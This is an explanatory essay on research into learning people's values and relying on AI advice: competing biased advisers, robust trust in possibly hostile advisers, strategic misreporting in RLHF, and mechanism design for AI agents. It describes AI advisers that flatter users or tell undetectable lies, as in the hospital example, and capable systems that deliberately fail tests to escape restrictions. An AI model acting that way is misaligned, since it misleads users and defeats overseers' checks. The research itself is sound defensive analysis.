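Some proposals for AI would have a system learn what people value and then act on it. People's interests can distort what the system learns in two ways. An adviser may mislead a person about what a policy would do, so that she supports one that doesn't serve her values. People may also exaggerate their own values when they know the system will act on the total of everybody's answers.

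### What an answer leaves unknown

Suppose a town asks its residents how much a flood barrier is worth to them, and will build it if the total is high enough. Each resident would pay $150 towards it, regardless of their answer. The barrier's value to a resident is the probability of a flood multiplied by what that resident would pay to avoid one. Anna and Ben answer honestly. Carl wants the barrier, so he overstates its value to him by 50%.

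| Resident | Believed probability of a flood | Value of avoiding it | True worth of the barrier | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | $1,000 | $300 | $300 |
| Ben | 60% | $500 | $300 | $300 |
| Carl | 50% | $400 | $200 | $300 |

All three give the same answer, although they have different values. If the true probability is 60 per cent, a system that assumed everybody knew this and answered honestly would estimate that each of them values avoiding a flood at $500. That estimate is right for Ben, half the true figure for Anna and too high for Carl.

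The town could announce the true probability and ask again, but this would separate beliefs from values only for people who answer honestly. Anna's answer would double to $600, which would reveal both her earlier belief and her value of $1,000. Ben's would stay the same. If Carl still added half, his answer would rise to $360. The increase of a fifth would correctly show that his earlier belief was 50 per cent, but the system would estimate his value at $600 instead of $400.

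The town also has to trust whoever supplies the facts. An adviser who wanted the barrier could raise Anna's answer to $900 by persuading her that a flood was 90 per cent likely, without changing her preferences over outcomes.

An adviser can distort people's beliefs without favouring any policy. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that cares about both accuracy and how well off its user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. They argue that users who expect this tilt can correct for it but still learn less, because the advice depends less on the facts, while users who underestimate it mistake flattery for information. The distortion matters most when a user's political preferences and prior beliefs conflict. Researchers can measure it by independently varying the preferences and beliefs that users state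 and observing how the advice changes.

### Advisers whose biases cancel

A user who can't find an unbiased adviser may be able to consult several with different biases. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that this can be as good as having one adviser who shares her values completely. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities comes close to her own:

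u(a, y) ≈ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c

Here u is the user's utility from action a in state y, and U₁ to Uₖ are the advisers' utilities. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and c is a constant. ε is the largest gap between the two sides over all actions and states. The set of all such averages is called the *convex hull* of the advisers' utilities, so the condition requires the user's utility to lie in or near it. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

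Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems owned by drug companies. Suppose two companies make the only two drugs for a condition. Each system's utility is the benefit to the patient, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its owner's drug. Averaged over the two systems, the bonus is 0.15 whichever drug she chooses, so it doesn't affect the comparison between the drugs. The average utility matches the doctor's own, apart from this constant, although neither system's utility does.

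Another of their examples shows that the advisers must also respond to one another. A judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor gets 2 if a guilty defendant is convicted, 1 if an innocent one is convicted and 0 if the defendant is acquitted. The defence lawyer gets 2 if an innocent defendant is acquitted, 1 if a guilty one is acquitted and 0 if the defendant is convicted. The judge's payoff is therefore the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs. Both lawyers know the truth, and each commits in advance to a rule for what to report.

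If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reports nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Guilt is then exactly 50 per cent likely after an "innocent" report, which leaves the judge indifferent, and he acquits when indifferent. His average payoff is 5/3, the same as if he convicted everybody without listening.

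The prosecutor can double his average payoff, from 2/3 to 4/3, by taking the defence lawyer's rule into account and identifying the guilty defendants she reports as innocent. If neither of them reported anything, she would gain by identifying the innocent defendants. The judge gets the full payoff of 2 in every equilibrium.

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose the advisers are in equilibrium and one of them switches to telling the user everything she needs. She would act in the same way whichever adviser switched. No adviser gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise. That average equals the user's own payoff, apart from a constant, so she is already doing as well as she would with an honest adviser. If the average matches her payoff only approximately, she loses at most 2ε.

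Collina and colleagues prove this for cases where a perfectly aligned adviser could show the user her best action. They also have a result for cases where such an adviser could teach her only roughly how good each action is. She must then report her current estimates honestly throughout the conversation, and choose actions more often the better they look, without always choosing the one that looks best. If she always did, a tiny difference in what she had learned could reverse her choice, so her choice could depend on which adviser had taught her. Her information and the advisers' must also overlap to some extent, rather than being useful only in combination.

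This second guarantee is of little practical use as it stands, because even with only two possible actions, the formula requires about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to keep the error in her estimates below 0.1 with 95 per cent probability.

In the third result, the user tests all the advisers beforehand and then consults only the one that serves her best on average. She again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, and this time the proof needs no assumption about how much such an adviser could teach her. She would choose an adviser who offered perfectly aligned advice, so the outcome would be the same whichever adviser offered it. This seems the most useful of the three results, because an employer might well choose an AI supplier this way.

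### Tests of the convex-hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of language models come closer to a set of values than any single model does. For each dataset, they fitted non-negative weights to the target ratings and tested the weights on held-out items.

| Data | Target values | Advisers | Mean squared error, compared with the best single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, 1,000 moral scenarios | GPT-4.1-mini, told to judge by common sense | the same model with 100 rewordings of that instruction | about 52% lower |
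| MovieLens, film ratings | average ratings by viewers | 100 rewordings of an instruction to rate films as an average viewer | about 75% lower |

The best combinations used only about 18 of the 100 advisers for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens. A simple average of all 100 did badly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single adviser. Some combination of advisers made their biases largely cancel, but this didn't happen automatically.

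For each of several surveys in OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys, the researchers used the answers of nine language models and 50 randomly chosen people. The best combination of models again matched people's answers more closely than any single model did, and the match generally improved as the researchers added models.

These tests support the idea that a mixture of models can represent a person better than one model can. They are weaker evidence that the theorems' condition holds. In the ETHICS test, the same language model played the human and the advisers. More importantly, ε is the largest error over all actions and states, while the tests measured average squared error. A mixture could halve the average error and still be badly wrong about the one decision an adviser wants to influence.

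Collina and colleagues also simulated the version in which the user picks one adviser, with up to six advisers and a single message. In every case she did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. Adding a second adviser usually helped her considerably.

### Shared biases and broken commitments

A bias that all the advisers share doesn't cancel out. If the doctor in the drug example can also prescribe nothing, the average of the two systems' utilities adds 0.15 to either drug and nothing to prescribing nothing, so it favours treatment. With the best choice of c, ε is 0.075, and the theorem bounds the doctor's loss at 0.15. In the courtroom example, replacing the defence lawyer with a second prosecutor would leave the judge with 5/3. Both prosecutors would keep quiet, because the judge already convicts everyone.

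Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could hold if every developer aims at the user's values and misses at random. With ten possible actions and ten states, their formula requires 415 independently drawn models for a 95 per cent chance that the simple average is never wrong by more than 0.1. Only a handful of companies make the leading models, and they train them on similar text with similar methods, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If they all gain from pleasing the user, as the AI in Egorov and Sonin's model does, competition gives them no reason to tell her what she doesn't want to hear.

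The theorems also require advisers to commit to a way of answering before they learn the facts. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a company fixes a model's parameters before releasing it, and users can then learn how it behaves. Hasani Balyani and colleagues disagree and treat language models' advice as cheap talk. A model usually answers after seeing the relevant facts, and it can't commit to a policy that outsiders can verify.

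Both descriptions fit some cases. Fixed parameters make a model's behaviour predictable to someone who can test it thoroughly, but a company can change the model's instructions overnight, and a user may not notice a bias that appears only on rare questions. Without commitment there is always a babbling equilibrium, in which the advice carries no information, so no theorem could guarantee the user good advice in every equilibrium. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer, without commitment, would tell the judge nothing useful, for the same reason that two AI debaters would tell a judge nothing useful if nobody could check their claims. Collina and colleagues accept that cheap-talk models may become more relevant as AI agents start to remember and adapt.

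### Limits on what one adviser will reveal

A user with only one adviser can't rely on competition. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a user who has to guess the answers to several yes-or-no questions. Her adviser knows the answers, wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible, and can commit to a rule for what to tell her.

Suppose there is one question, and the answer is "yes" with probability 0.3. The adviser always recommends "yes" when the answer is "yes", and does so three times in seven when the answer is "no". A recommendation of "yes" is right half the time, which is just enough for the user to follow it. Overall, the user is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if she had always guessed "no".

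With several unrelated questions, the adviser can do this for each, and the user again gains nothing. If the answers are related, the rule that suits the adviser best may reveal something useful to the user. Yachbes and Tardos prove that she will still make at least half the mistakes she would have made alone, so her score can rise by at most 50 per cent. The largest gain they demonstrate, in an example with six questions, is about 26 per cent. Their bound limits how much such an adviser can help, whereas Collina and colleagues' theorems give a minimum that the user can count on when she has suitable competing advisers.

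### Advice from a source that may be hostile

Users often don't know whether an adviser is biased, or in which direction. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) assumes that the adviser tells the truth with a known probability α and might otherwise say anything. The user wants the rule for acting on the advice that gives her the best result if an untruthful adviser does whatever is worst for her.

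They show that she should take moderate claims at face value and treat extreme ones as less extreme. In their medical example, an AI reports the probability that a patient is ill, and a doctor combines this with her own judgement to decide whether to order more tests. Missing an illness and testing a healthy patient are equally bad. The doctor should accept reports within the following ranges and replace any report outside its range with the nearest end of that range.

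| Probability that the AI is truthful | Reports to take at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | none |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the AI is truthful with probability 0.75 and reports a 95 per cent chance of illness, while the doctor's own evidence suggests 30 per cent. If she believed the report, the combined probability would be 89 per cent and she would order tests. If she treats the report as 64 per cent, the combined probability is 43 per cent and she doesn't order them. The rule prevents a hostile adviser from determining her decision alone. She doesn't need to commit to it in advance, because it is also her best response to an adviser who is trying to harm her.

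An adviser who is truthful less than half the time is useless on a yes-or-no question, because a hostile one can lie just often enough to make the answers uninformative. Lying becomes harder when there are more possible answers. If an AI knows which of ten equally likely diagnoses is right and tells the truth 20 per cent of the time, a doctor who follows its advice will be right at least 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if she guesses. In some problems with N possible states, advice is worth having whenever the adviser is truthful with probability greater than 1/N.

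The weak point is α, the probability that an advanced AI system is truthful. The right level of trust depends heavily on α, and nobody knows how to measure it.

Checking an adviser's claims against known statistics may not expose a harmful lie. In an example from *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a treatment would help 40 per cent of patients and harm the rest. A hospital gives an AI a new piece of data that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks how the data relates to the need for treatment. The patients who need treatment are exactly those in the smaller group. A hostile AI could report that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. This agrees with the known total of 40 per cent, so the hospital can't detect the lie. It then treats everyone in the larger group and harms them all.

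In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang 2026, revised version), the hospital can fix the share of patients treated in each known group and limit how informative the AI's data can be. A cautious hospital should rely on the AI only for groups in which the treatment helps about half the patients, where the hospital's own records are least useful. A hospital that accepts more risk can also rely on the AI for groups with more predictable results. For a group that the treatment rarely helps, the hospital should allow data that could prove a patient needs treatment, but may limit data that could prove a patient would be harmed.

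Both papers recommend deciding in advance how much influence to give a system, instead of trying to learn its preferences. This fits a result in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) that to let an agent make every decision for her, a person would need its values to be almost identical to her own, even if she understood its reasoning perfectly. She can accept a larger difference if she delegates only a limited set of decisions.

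### People who exaggerate what they value

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, usually comparisons between pairs of answers. A rater who understands how the system combines these comparisons may be able to get a model closer to her own wishes by misreporting which answers she prefers.

Averaging people's answers makes it easy to gain by exaggerating. Suppose three people choose how cautious a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ideals are 3, 4 and 8. The average is 5. If the third person says 10 instead of 8, the average rises to 5.67, which she prefers. If the system used the median, the result would be 4, and she couldn't change it by exaggerating.

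A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Taking the median report is strategyproof when people are choosing a point on a line and each prefers points closer to her ideal. Standard RLHF is not strategyproof. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when people's reasons for their choices are hidden from the system, RLHF in effect uses the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how many comparisons it wins.

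For example, suppose three people rank answer A above B and B above C, while two others rank B above A and A above C. Each person's first choice gets 2 points and the second choice gets 1. If everyone is honest, A beats B by 8 points to 7. But if the two who prefer B claim to rank C above A, A's score falls to 6 and their favorite, B, wins.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic participant can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, she disagrees strongly with everybody else and pretends to care intensely about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody, including her. Because her preferences look strong, the method gives them great weight, and the result moves towards what she really wants.

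### The price of honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method for k people can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total welfare. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

This can lose most of the available value. Suppose each of ten people has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, while an eleventh answer is worth 0.99 to each of them. The total is 9.9 if the system gives the eleventh answer, but only 1 if it follows any one person, even one picked at random. A system that chose between two fixed answers could do even worse, because everyone might dislike both. To find the compromise, a system has to know how strongly people feel, which they have a reason to misreport.

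This is a worst case, and better results are possible under extra assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each person's values separately, allowing cautiously for errors in the estimates, and taking the median for each feature of the answers. The method requires that the system can adjust the features independently, for example by making answers shorter without making them less polite. People can then gain only a little by misreporting, and the gain shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons. With enough people and data, the result approaches the best one for the group.

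This could require a lot of data, because part of the loss in their bound grows with the number of people unless each person supplies more. If the group doubles, each person must supply four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe every strategyproof method as one that in effect gives each person a menu of ways the system could behave and adopts her favourite. The menu depends only on what the others report, so she has no reason to lie.

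One such method is to hold a separate vote on every question the system will face. Suppose a system allocates kidneys, and two people slightly prefer one patient while a third strongly prefers another. The vote counts only which patient each person prefers, so the third person can't gain by exaggerating, but it also ignores the strength of her preference even if it is sincere. Another method is to pick one person at random and follow her wishes. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as this lottery, so a developer wouldn't have to hand the system over to one person.

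Payments can also encourage honesty. *VCG mechanisms*, which some researchers have adapted to RLHF, charge people for the effect their reports have on others. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adds that most payment schemes assume people report only once, whereas workers who report repeatedly can also misreport to gain influence later.

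These theorems show what people could gain by misreporting, but not how often they do it. In the committee experiments in Bonn and Berlin, most people were honest even when lying would have paid slightly more. A paid annotator who compares answers to cooking questions probably has little reason to lie, but a political campaign that could place supporters among the annotators of a widely used model would have much more to gain.

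### Asking AI systems about their own preferences

The same problem arises if the agent with unknown preferences is an AI system. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study how a designer could get such an agent to report honestly what it wants and what it can do. The agent can say anything about its preferences, but its abilities are like hard evidence because it can't pass a test that is beyond them, though it can fail one on purpose.

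Suppose the designer tests an AI system and then decides what it may do. If more capable systems are also less biased, the designer wants to give them more freedom. A capable system then has an incentive to show its ability, and a less capable one can't imitate it. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the designer does as well as if she had known everything from the start.

If more capable systems are more biased, the designer would like to restrict them more tightly. But a capable system can avoid the restrictions by deliberately failing the test, so she learns nothing useful from testing and can do no better than give every system the same permissions. Whether testing is worthwhile therefore depends on how bias varies with ability, which she can't learn from the results.

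With several AI agents, she can also ask each one to predict the others' reports and reward it for accuracy. If agents with different preferences and abilities also have different beliefs about one another, large enough rewards can make honesty the best choice for all of them. Bergemann and colleagues treat this as a theoretical benchmark because it assumes free and unlimited rewards. It also assumes that the agents want the rewards.

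There is some evidence against assuming that. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that language models choose consistently between pairs of outcomes. They then offered the models outcomes that the models had appeared to value highly, in return for better work on realistic tasks. They conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. The experiment tested only rewards promised in a prompt, so it doesn't show that rewards used in training, which change the model directly, would fail.

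Questionnaires may also mislead us about how a model will act. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences that models express in standard tests with those that best explain their choices in strategic games. The models put more weight on their partner's payoff and on the environment in the tests than in the games, and the gap in environmental concern appeared in every model. A designer who relied on the tests would therefore overestimate how much weight these models give to others' interests when several goals compete.
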